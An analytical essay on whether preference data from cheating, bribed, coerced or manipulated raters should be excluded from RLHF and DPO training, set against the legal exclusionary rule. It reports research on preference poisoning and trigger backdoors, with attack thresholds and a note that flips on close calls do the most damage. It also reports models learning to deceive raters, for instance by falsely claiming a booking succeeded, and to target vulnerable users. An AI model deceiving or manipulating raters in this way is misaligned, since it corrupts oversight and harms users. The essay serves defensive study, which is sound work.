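# Should Feedback from Compromised Raters Be Excluded from AI Training, and on What Principle?

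## How human ratings train a model and how courts exclude evidence

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human judgements. They show a person, called a rater, two answers to the same request, record which one the rater prefers, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. Most raters are contractors, and some are ordinary users.

Some raters turn out to be compromised, because they cheated or because someone bribed, threatened or manipulated them. A developer may learn of this only after the model is in use. Everything those raters supplied is tainted data, including the judgements that happen to be right. The developer could delete the data and retrain the model, give the data less weight in future training, or leave things as they are. The fact that bad data makes bad models is a reason to delete the wrong judgements, but not the right ones.

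Courts have argued for more than a century about a similar problem, what to do with true evidence that the police obtained illegally. United States law is unusually strict, and its exclusionary rule keeps such evidence out of criminal trials. Judges wrote that rule with searches of houses in mind, and the analogy to training data is poor in places.

### From a rater's choice to a finished model

The standard way to train a model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts (requests to the model), and the team trained GPT-3, which until then had only learned to continue text, to produce similar answers.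 Then, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers that the models had generated. If the 40 had shared that work evenly, each would have handled roughly 800 prompts, so a single cheat would have supplied about 2.5% of the rankings.

The record of a rater's choice contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Some early projects asked raters to rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers reduced this to a binary signal for training. The preferred answer is preferred only to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Because the record doesn't include the reason for the choice, a bribed rater's choice looks the same as an honest one.

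Developers mostly buy these records from data vendors. Many applications also collect preferences from their users, through side-by-side answers or thumbs-up buttons, though some developers use these only for evaluation. By Lambert's account, a small vendor contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Developers therefore already discard preference data routinely, but they do it for poor quality, which is a different ground from a bad history.

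The next step is to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly raters would score an answer. It usually rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, and r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher, P is about 88%, and if A scores 2 points lower, P is about 12%. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, points out that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change P. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers.

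Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It computes a loss for each record, −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), and changes the model to lower the average loss. Suppose the model already scores the better of two answers 2 points higher. An honest record of that pair has a loss of 0.13, while a record in which a cheat picked the worse answer has a loss of 2.13. Each record pushes on the gap between the scores with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.12 for the honest record and 0.88 for the false one. The procedure therefore gives the surprising vote about seven times as much weight, with no built-in discount. The total damage also depends on how many records are false, and honest records normally outnumber them.

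Only now do the ratings reach the policy, which is the model that people will actually use. The policy generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal in a form equivalent to this:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

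In this expression, x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The reference is the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty partly because the reward model is accurate only for answers fairly similar to those that raters judged.

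For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. A compromised rater still affects it through the reward model's scores, which apply to answers that no rater saw. Developers can also repeat the whole cycle by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. A bad batch in one round then affects which answers honest raters compare in the next.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the goal above and showed that its exact solution lets one rewrite the reward in terms of the policy itself:

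r(x, y) = β × log(policy(y given x) / reference(y given x)) + a term that depends only on x

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The recorded choices can then train the policy directly. Training on each choice raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the adjustment is larger the more wrongly the policy currently ranks the pair. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also explains that this method needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

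Before deciding what to do about the policy, a developer using RLHF could refit the reward model without the suspect records and compare the old scores with the new ones to see what effect those records had. This would probably take little compute. DPO doesn't allow this check because it trains no separate reward model.

Current models learn not only from human preferences but also from tasks whose answers a program can check and from preferences that other AI models supply. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies that train the latest models knows the balance between human and AI preference data in them.

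### The exclusionary rule, from Weeks to Mapp

Under the old common law, courts accepted relevant evidence no matter how it was obtained. The encyclopedia entry *Exclusionary Rule* explains that the victim of an illegal search could sue the intruders for trespass, but the evidence stayed in the case. According to Justia's *Development of the Exclusionary Rule*, the United States Supreme Court still held this view in 1904 but dropped it in 1914.

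The case that changed it began in Kansas City, Missouri, in December 1911. Police arrested Fremont Weeks, who worked for an express company, and searched his room without a warrant after a neighbour told them where to find the key. They returned later that day with a United States marshal, who also had no warrant and took letters from a drawer. Prosecutors charged Weeks with using the mail to transport lottery tickets. Before the trial, he asked for his property back. The trial court ordered the return of whatever had no bearing on the charge and let the prosecution keep the rest, according to the full opinion on FindLaw.

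In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. The government had argued that courts should not inquire into how evidence was obtained. Justice Day answered that if prosecutors could use letters taken in this way, the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, "might as well be stricken from the Constitution." The ruling covered what the federal marshal took but not what the local police took, because the amendment then bound only the federal government.

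State courts could keep using such evidence for another 47 years. In 1949 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the states, too, must respect the right against unreasonable searches, but it let them choose other means of enforcing it. In 1957 Cleveland police, looking for a man wanted for questioning about a bombing, forced their way into Dollree Mapp's house and held up a paper they claimed was a warrant. She grabbed it, and they handcuffed her and searched the house. They found obscene books and pictures, and Ohio convicted her of possessing them. The prosecution never produced a warrant. In the Court's *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), Justice Clark held for the majority that evidence from unconstitutional searches is inadmissible in state courts as well. Cleveland State University's *Mapp v. Ohio* quotes a historian's estimate that the decision imposed the rule on half the states at once.

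The Court soon refused to free prisoners whom states had convicted on such evidence before *Mapp*, a limit that may be relevant to developers who have already trained a model. It has since added several exceptions to the rule. In *When Does the Exclusionary Rule Apply?*, Smith (2022) concludes that recent cases have narrowed the rule without abolishing it.

Before trial, the accused asks the court to suppress the evidence, and a judge decides without a jury. Only a victim of the search may make this request, and they must prove the violation. The *Exclusionary Rule* entry gives the example of police who stop a driver for speeding, search the glove compartment without consent or good grounds, and find cocaine. The judge suppresses the cocaine even though it is real and the driver is probably guilty, and the case fails.

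Lawyers give three rationales for excluding evidence. The reliability rationale is that some evidence, such as hearsay, is too untrustworthy for whoever decides the case to hear. The deterrence rationale is that officials will stop breaking the rules if they gain nothing by it. Clark, quoting an earlier case, wrote in *Mapp* that exclusion works "by removing the incentive to disregard" the constitutional guarantee. The integrity rationale is that a court should not become a party to lawbreaking by relying on the evidence it produces. This rationale appears in Street Law's *Mapp v. Ohio / Excerpts from the Majority Opinion* (2020) as "the imperative of judicial integrity".

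Reliability gives no reason to exclude the cocaine in the example. It justifies other rules of evidence, but courts have had to justify the constitutional rule by deterrence and integrity, and the modern Court relies on deterrence alone. Preference data is different because a bribe or a threat can easily make a rating false as well as improperly obtained.

### Refusing evidence and discounting it

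Admissibility is whether the people deciding a case may consider a piece of evidence, and weight is how much they let it count once they have it. A jury may hear a witness with a grudge and believe half of the testimony, but it may not hear a coerced confession. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Mapp* that the Constitution bars such a confession "without regard to its reliability", so it is excluded even when other evidence fully confirms it.

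The same distinction exists in training, though the mathematics hides it. A developer can multiply each record's loss by a weight w:

total loss = sum over all records of w × [−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)]

A weight of 1 counts the record fully, 0.3 discounts it, and 0 excludes it. Mathematically, exclusion is just the lowest weight, so an engineer could reasonably ask why it needs a separate doctrine.

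Discounting and excluding data differ in how the developer sets w. When a developer discounts data, w depends on how informative the data seems to be, so a rater who took a bribe but agrees with trusted colleagues 95% of the time would keep a high weight. When a developer excludes data for the sake of deterrence or integrity, w is 0 because of how the data was produced, and high measured accuracy can't raise it. The two approaches give the same result for worthless data but different results for tainted data that is useful, so developers need a principle for deciding what to do with the latter.

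Removing a record before training also works better than telling jurors to disregard something improper they have heard, because jurors can't forget it when told to, while the removed record never affects the model. Deleting the record from the dataset after training doesn't change the model.

### Who plays which part

A compromised rater is a poor match for the policeman whose wrongdoing leads a court to throw out evidence. The marshal in *Weeks* broke the rules to help the side that would use the letters. But a rater who clicks at random to finish sooner has no interest in how the model turns out, and a rater acting under threat is closer to a suspect who confesses under pressure.

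A rater's work resembles that of a witness or a juror. Each judgement is a kind of testimony about two answers, and the reward model pools thousands of these judgements into a standard that no single rater set, much as a verdict comes from many votes. The choice of comparison matters somewhat, because courts treat a lying witness differently from a bribed juror. The usual remedy for a lying witness is to let the other side expose the lie, which affects how much weight the testimony receives, while a bribed juror puts the verdict itself in doubt. Ratings are probably closer to jurors' votes, because nobody cross-examines a rater and the record contains no reasons to examine.

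If anyone in AI training corresponds to the police officer who obtains evidence illegally, it is whoever obtained the ratings, either the developer's own staff or the vendor that recruited and managed the raters. Sometimes no one does, as when outsiders try to manipulate a public feedback button. In *Weeks*, the Court treated the federal marshal's seizures differently from those of the local police, although both had entered without a warrant, so it mattered who had done the wrong and on whose behalf.

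The developer has two roles that a criminal court keeps separate. It gains from the data, as the prosecution does, and it rules on whether to keep the data, as the judge does, with no higher court to review the ruling. Even a separate judge may rule badly. The trial court in *Weeks* gave back the papers that were useless to the prosecution and kept the ones that helped. A developer that removes tainted ratings only when they lower its test scores follows the same policy. That may be sensible quality control, but it isn't exclusion in the legal sense, because the developer never gives up data it wanted to keep.

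Excluding evidence in court depends on a defendant with a motive to uncover the illegality, and Smith remarks that defendants still have powerful incentives to seek exclusion. AI training has no one in the same position. Several groups have some stake in tainted ratings, but none receives notice or has a hearing at which to object. A coerced rater suffered the wrong, but nobody is using the ratings to convict that rater. Users live with the resulting model but can't know who rated what. Honest raters can't know when false ratings dilute their own.

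Outsiders can't easily check how rating data affects a model's behaviour. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes this link as "largely unaudited", since the companies keep both the data and the training process private. An employee of the company that paid for a batch of ratings is therefore best placed to discover that it is tainted.

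## What makes a rater compromised

Many ratings that seem wrong come from raters who aren't compromised. Raters misread answers, have different tastes, and share habits such as preferring long replies. The definition of a compromised rater therefore has to depend on how the rater reached a judgement, not on whether the judgement is right.

Developers pay raters to compare two answers by an agreed method and report the result truthfully. A rater is compromised if the rating came from cheating, malice, bribery, coercion or manipulation. Someone who takes a bribe is compromised even if they happen to pick the better answer. A rater who follows the method but picks the worse answer is only mistaken.

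The agreed method matters because projects have different rules. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, let annotators consult search engines and chatbots while they checked preferences. A rater who asked a chatbot for help there did nothing wrong, but the same act would be cheating on a project that bans AI, even if both raters submitted identical labels.

### Mistakes, tastes and shared habits

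Disagreement is the easiest warning sign to compute, but it proves very little. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human choices in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset, with those of eight high-scoring reward models. None of the models agreed with the human in 7.11% of the records, and only one to three agreed in another 18.66%, which together make up over a quarter of the dataset.

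To find out why, the team sampled 160 records and had three people judge each one afresh and explain their reasoning. They found several causes, none of which requires misconduct. Some records were plainly mislabelled. Others involved very subjective questions, or people who applied different criteria or thresholds. In some pairs both answers were harmful, wrong or irrelevant, and the original raters still had to choose one.

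Mislabelling accounted for 64% of the cases in which all eight reward models and most of the new reviewers contradicted the original choice. In one record that no reward model agreed with, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rater preferred an answer suggesting that the user ask the dog what it needs over one suggesting a bed and toys. Perhaps the rater misclicked, liked the joke, or was clicking at random. The record would look the same in each case, so "mislabelling" describes the result without ruling out cheating. A rater who clicks at random also picks the better answer about half the time, and those choices would go unnoticed among the records everyone agrees on.

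Careful raters disagree a lot too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people rated each pair of answers. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, even after excluding pairs on which no rater had a strong view. Most of the disagreement came from individual taste or unclear requests. In one pair, both answers discussed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53, and neither length is wrong.

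Some raters have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often give an answer only because the task requires one. This can show up when someone is asked the same question twice and gives different answers. When the team removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They suggest excluding or discounting answers with no preference behind them. Doing so is a judgment about the quality of the data and doesn't imply misconduct by the rater.

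Raters who share a bias make the same errors and agree with each other, so a check for agreement won't catch them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for longer answers, and for fluent answers that are wrong, among the common sources of error in preference data. A check for agreement may also miss copying, since raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree.

### Four test cases

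Suppose that a contractor has supplied 800 comparisons, roughly one person's share of the InstructGPT rankings, before the developer learns that something was wrong. It could be any of the following:

- Copied labels: the contractor gave each pair to a chatbot and submitted its choice, against the project's rules.
- Coerced labels: the contractor judged every pair honestly, but under threat or in unlawful working conditions.
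- Bought or malicious labels: the contractor took money to favour answers that recommend a certain company's products, or picked the worse answer on purpose.
- Swayed labels: the contractor was honest and free, but the model had learned to win approval by deceiving or manipulating whoever rated it.

Random clicking belongs with copied labels, because in both cases the rater skips the comparison. A saboteur has to compare the answers properly to know which is worse, and then lies about the result. If a threat dictates which answer to pick, the label belongs with the bought ones, since the choice serves an outside interest. The remaining coerced labels, where the threat doesn't dictate the answer, are a deliberately awkward case because nothing is wrong with the judgements themselves.

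The cases also differ in who did wrong. A copier cheats the developer, whereas a coerced rater is the victim. When a model sways its raters, nobody may have intended harm.

### Dismissals on OpenAI's projects

Cox (2026) reported on copied labels in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the news site 404 Media on September 22. The article drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Such projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

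Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes contractors who read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique several answers from ChatGPT. The summaries and critiques matter for detection because they contain the rater's own prose, which a preference label doesn't.

The contractors are not allowed to use AI for any of this. Two of the three told Cox that people had been fired for it, and one contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". One admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had "just needed a little boost" and had found no joy in the job.

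Other contractors check for AI use by looking for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many em dashes, and work finished very quickly. According to an internal document that Cox quotes, they are not allowed to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, or to use AI themselves, even for grammar. They are also not allowed to tell a suspect what aroused suspicion, since people who know the signs can hide them. The document advises them to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask each other whether they are looking at AI. "Usually the answer is yes," one of them said, which could mean that the suspicions are usually right or that colleagues agree too readily.

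Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. It said that when it confirms an expert has used AI on a task, "we immediately remove them from the project." Mercor did not mention the ratings that the person had already submitted in that statement. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether anyone deleted the ratings, gave them less weight, or used them as they were.

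A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too, but added, in the part Slashdot quotes, that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse." This is one anonymous person's word, and nothing ties the sabotage to OpenAI in particular.

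### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) recounts a 2025 report by the magazine *Inc.* on leaked documents from Scale AI, a data vendor that had worked for Google. One programme was supposed to employ experts in various fields to train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes." Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. A former manager recalled another team sending over 800 spammers at once.

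Scale AI disputed the story. Its spokesperson said the documents showed that the company had safeguards to find and remove spam before customers received anything. Unlike Mercor's statement, this is a claim about the data. If it is correct, Scale AI had already removed the spam, and Google never trained on it. The former contractors thought nobody could catch all the spammers, which suggests that some spam got through, but Landymore doesn't know how much. Most of the spam he describes was bad writing, which is easier to spot than a careless choice between two answers.

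The attempts to stop the spam were crude. Supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT to find AI-generated text, the kind of software that OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to use. Some memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban treats nationality as evidence of cheating, excludes honest raters along with the spammers, and narrows the range of people whose preferences the model learns.

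Neither Cox nor Landymore reports bribery or rating under threat, though Landymore mentions accusations of wage theft against Scale AI. So the evidence for bought and coerced labels is weaker than the evidence for copied ones.

### Models that manipulate their raters

The idea of swayed labels comes from experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to the users, the users gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the team trained the model on those ratings. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of the scenarios, but within a few rounds it had learned harmful ways to please the users.

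In one scenario, a user asks the model to book a flight, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to react badly when told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The rater's thumbs up was sincere, but the model had produced it by lying.

The team also tested whether a few vulnerable users would be enough, by making only 2% of users gullible in a scenario resembling therapy. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encourage habits such as substance abuse, while treating everyone else properly. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training, so a developer that looked only at average behaviour would have missed the problem.

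Williams and colleagues then tried something close to exclusion, using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the flight scenario it partly backfired. With the obvious lies filtered out, the model learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler manipulation, so the next version was trained on it. This is a serious objection to relying on exclusion alone for swayed labels.

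These users were simulated, and the team concede that some of their behaviour was unrealistic. They also cite a study from about the same time, in which Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can lead models to mislead real, paid raters about factual and coding questions. Paid raters should be harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI has had trouble with sycophancy, or excessive flattery, notably in GPT-4o. Cox reports that OpenAI's contractors now train ChatGPT to flatter less.

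Flattery is a borderline case between swayed labels and shared bias. If raters like long answers and the model becomes wordier, few people would say it had manipulated anyone. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the rater would withdraw the rating after learning what the model did to earn it. The customer without a flight surely would, while someone who enjoys long answers probably wouldn't. The therapy scenario is harder, because a user who wants encouragement to take drugs might stand by the thumbs up.

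### From suspicion to proof

Developers rarely watch raters at work, so they usually have to infer compromise from clues. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about a similar problem, crowd workers who use language models to write their answers. Of the 100 who had run studies with written answers, 44 had noticed it. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusual speed, each cited by 63.6% of the 44. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI, and Velutharambath and colleagues consider such admissions the clearest basis for action.

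Of the 44 researchers, 56.8% excluded the suspect answers, 27.3% kept them with a warning label, 25.0% set them aside for separate analysis, and 13.6% included them with no special treatment. Some did more than one of these.

How much a clue proves depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a test flags 90% of cheats and 5% of honest raters. If 5% of 1,000 raters cheat, the test flags 45 cheats and about 48 honest raters, so a flagged rater is slightly more likely to be honest. If 30% cheat, it flags 270 cheats and 35 honest raters, so 89% of those flagged are cheats. Velutharambath and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use language models when they write, though the figure for vetted contractors may be quite different. A second clue would strengthen the case a lot if it were independent of the first. Speed and formulaic prose probably aren't independent, because an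 experienced rater may well work fast and write formulaically.

Style is no help at all when the rater submits only a choice. For that situation, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the developer get a chatbot to label the same comparisons. It then takes the comparisons to which the chatbot gave one particular label, say A, and computes a score for each rater, which in the simplest case is:

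score = agreement with another rater on the same comparison − agreement across different comparisons

Suppose honest raters choose A in 70% of these comparisons, and two of them agree 75% of the time on the same comparison. Their answers to two unrelated comparisons would match 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so an honest rater scores the difference, 0.17. A copier who always submits A agrees with an honest rater 70% of the time in both cases and scores 0, so the score measures what a rater's own judgment adds to the chatbot's answer.

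Tests on two datasets of subjective labels suggest that the method can identify people who copy or guess on some of their tasks. It is less reliable against someone who works out the honest answer and then decides when to cheat, as a bribed rater or a saboteur might. Catching that person could require many checks against answers known to be correct.

Developers have even less control over ordinary users, whom they can't give test questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and then estimating how attentive the user is:

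P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is how often people in general prefer the stronger model's answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If p is 70%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. The two are easy to tell apart over 800 choices, but over ten, a random clicker has about a 17% chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times. A saboteur and a sincere user who happens to prefer the weaker model's style would both need a negative η, which the formula doesn't allow.

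A single clue, such as finishing very quickly, is enough reason to hold a rater's records out of the next training run while trusted raters redo a sample, but not to dismiss the rater. If the sample confirms a pattern across hundreds of records, the developer can reasonably treat everything from that rater as unreliable, even though it can't tell which labels are false.

Discarding data can require less proof than dismissing a rater, because a wrongful dismissal takes away someone's income, while wrongly discarding 800 honest ratings costs the developer some money. Courts likewise require more proof for a criminal conviction than for a civil claim. But too low a standard can still harm the model, because honest people with unusual tastes also look suspicious, and discarding their ratings leaves the model trained on too narrow a range of human preferences.

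An admission is stronger evidence that a rater cheated, but it may not reveal which ratings are bad. The saboteur's statement to Cox is of little use to developers because it was anonymous and covered work for several companies. A confession to the employer is more useful because the employer can ask when the cheating began and review all the rater's work since then.

None of this helps with coerced labels, since an honest judgement made under threat looks like any other honest judgement. Evidence of coercion has to come from the workers, or from contracts and pay records. For swayed labels, the developer should examine the model's answers instead of the rater. In the flight scenario, the log of the failed booking is enough to expose the lie, however satisfied the customer was.

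## Reliability: whether the ratings would mislead the model

The simplest reason to exclude ratings is that using them would make the model worse at what the developer is trying to teach it. Under the reliability principle, a developer excludes data when, and only when, this is true. A rater's misconduct therefore matters only as evidence that the ratings may be wrong.

Under this principle, innocent errors therefore count as much as cheating. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of preferences from AI models. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Nobody had cheated, but the uncorrected records would still be candidates for exclusion.

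As the cocaine example showed, reliability doesn't explain why courts exclude what the police find in an illegal search. In *Stone v. Powell* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority acknowledged that exclusion distracts a trial from the question of guilt, and that such physical evidence is "typically reliable and often the most probative information" about guilt. Courts exclude it anyway and accept that some verdicts will be wrong as a result. A developer that cared only about reliability would never exclude reliable ratings if doing so made the model less accurate.

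### How many bad labels it takes

Suppose that many raters compare two answers, A and B, and that 75% of honest raters prefer A. If the reward model fits their choices exactly, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the gap between its two scores:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

This quantity, the log-odds, is zero when raters split evenly and negative when most of them prefer B. Bad labels change it as follows:

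| Labels | Share choosing A | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All honest | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10% flipped at random | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% from raters who always choose B | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| 40% from raters who always choose B | 45% | −0.20 |

The 70% comes from 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25. Random flips do less damage than votes that always go to B, because some flips turn a vote for B into a vote for A. Either way, the model learns that A is better, but by a smaller margin.

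In the last row the preference reverses, and a small fraction of a dataset's labels can be enough to cause this. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 100,000 labels concern one topic, and hostile raters supply 400 of those, all for B. The 600 honest labels give A 450 votes, or 45% of the topic's total, so the model learns to prefer B on that topic. Yet the hostile labels are only 0.4% of the dataset. Spread evenly over all 100,000, they would have lowered A's share from 75% to 74.7%. The damage depends much more on how concentrated the hostile labels are than on their overall share, so a developer who knows only the overall share can't tell how bad it is.

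Comparisons are easiest to reverse when honest raters are almost evenly split. If a fraction p of honest raters prefers A, raters who always choose B can make it the majority choice by supplying more than 1 − 1/(2p) of the labels. That threshold is 47% when p is 95%, a third when p is 75%, and 9% when p is 55%. Public leaderboards, which rank chatbots from users' votes with the same formula, have a similar weakness. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulating under 2% of the votes was enough to move many models up two or three places.

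A reversal also does far more harm to the policy than a smaller margin does. In the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO, the policy's odds of giving A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If β = 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, a gap of 1.10 makes the policy favour A by about 59,000 to 1. A gap of 0.73 reduces that to about 1,500 to 1, a change users would never notice, but a gap of −0.20 makes the policy favour B by about 7 to 1. Real training stops well short of this solution, and a reward model also generalises from similar pairs, so these figures are only a rough guide to which errors do the most harm.

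### Planted behaviour

Most experiments on bad preference data involve an attacker with a specific aim. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 open models with DPO after altering 3% of the preference pairs to favour answers that mentioned a particular company, politician or political issue. They tied this behaviour to a trigger phrase in the prompt. With the trigger, mentions rose on average by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by more than 80 in the most vulnerable. Without it, most models behaved almost normally, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

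Larger models were not reliably less affected. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise was 16 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 78 for the 14-billion model, and 54 for the 32-billion model. The effect also varied by target within the same model. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned Trump 47 points more often but immigration less than 1 point more often. Developers can't use these results to set a safe amount of bad labels, because that amount depends on the model and on what the labels favour.

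*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller figure, 0.5%. The team used DPO to train models on 42,537 pairs about harmful requests, of which it had corrupted about 212. Earlier work on RLHF with a separate reward model had needed to corrupt at least 4% of the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average was 3.42 when the team had corrupted the most influential pairs and 2.26 when it had picked pairs at random.

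The 0.5% result is a worst case and a poor guide to what a dishonest contractor could do. The attack relied on a trigger in the prompts, which raters normally can't edit, and on access to a cleanly trained copy of the model to find the influential pairs. These pairs also differed between models, with almost no overlap between Llama 2 and the other two. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data. Corrupting a well-chosen 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as corrupting a random 50%. Fu and colleagues also gave their attacker more power than a rater has, since they rewrote some of the answers.

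*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied a much weaker attacker, an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. The developer then trains on everyone's votes together, so one person's votes can change the model for all users. In one test, the user promoted the false claim that an invented animal, the wag, exists. With 200 hostile votes among 2,000, the model's rate of choosing the false claim in two-choice questions rose from 5% to up to 65%, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

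The team also varied the number of votes. With 100 votes for false financial news among 10,000 honest ones, the model picked the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of bad votes matters more than their share. They attribute this to the bad votes all shifting the model in the same direction, while the honest ones concern other subjects and do little to counter the shift. This is the same situation as the 0.4% example, with no honest labels on the topic.

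These effects were much weaker outside multiple-choice questions. When the team asked what a wag was without offering choices, the model mostly gave its original answer. Even with 5,000 hostile votes out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. With DPO instead of the main training method, the figures were about 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. But a preference for insecure code did carry over, appearing in 60% of open-ended programming answers. This may be because the model already knew how to write such code and only had to do it more often.

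Models seem able to learn a ranking without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs meant to make a model hostile to AI. The preference the models learned carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. A developer that refits a reward model to see what suspect ratings did may therefore find a change in its scores that users would hardly notice in the answers of a model trained on those ratings.

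*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites an earlier proof that an attacker who adds false pairs must add them in proportion to the size of the dataset. This appears to contradict the finding about numbers, but the two results are probably compatible, because more honest data protects the model only on the topics it covers. In the worked example, hostile raters need more than 300 labels to outvote 600 honest ones on their topic, and more than 3,000 to outvote 6,000. Another million honest labels on unrelated topics would not change either threshold.

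Yang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified kind of model, that the minimum number of flipped labels grows with how strongly the honest data opposes the attacker's goal. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) finds that an attacker can succeed with fewer flips when the reward model relies on few features relative to the number of records. Neither result gives developers a threshold they could apply to a real model, but both are a reason to distrust any fixed percentage.

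### Ordinary errors and hidden damage

Models tolerate careless raters much better than raters who aim for a particular result. Wu trained two reward models on Anthropic-HH while swapping a growing share of the labels at random. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in the smaller model, while the larger one required 33%.

Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the clearest comparisons or the closest ones. Swapping the clearest left most of the signal intact, while swapping the closest nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, swapping the closest comparisons did almost as much damage as randomly swapping half of the whole dataset. This fits the arithmetic above, where reversing a 55% preference takes far fewer votes than reversing a 95% one. A bribed rater who cheats only on close calls could therefore do a lot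 of harm while agreeing with colleagues on all the obvious ones.

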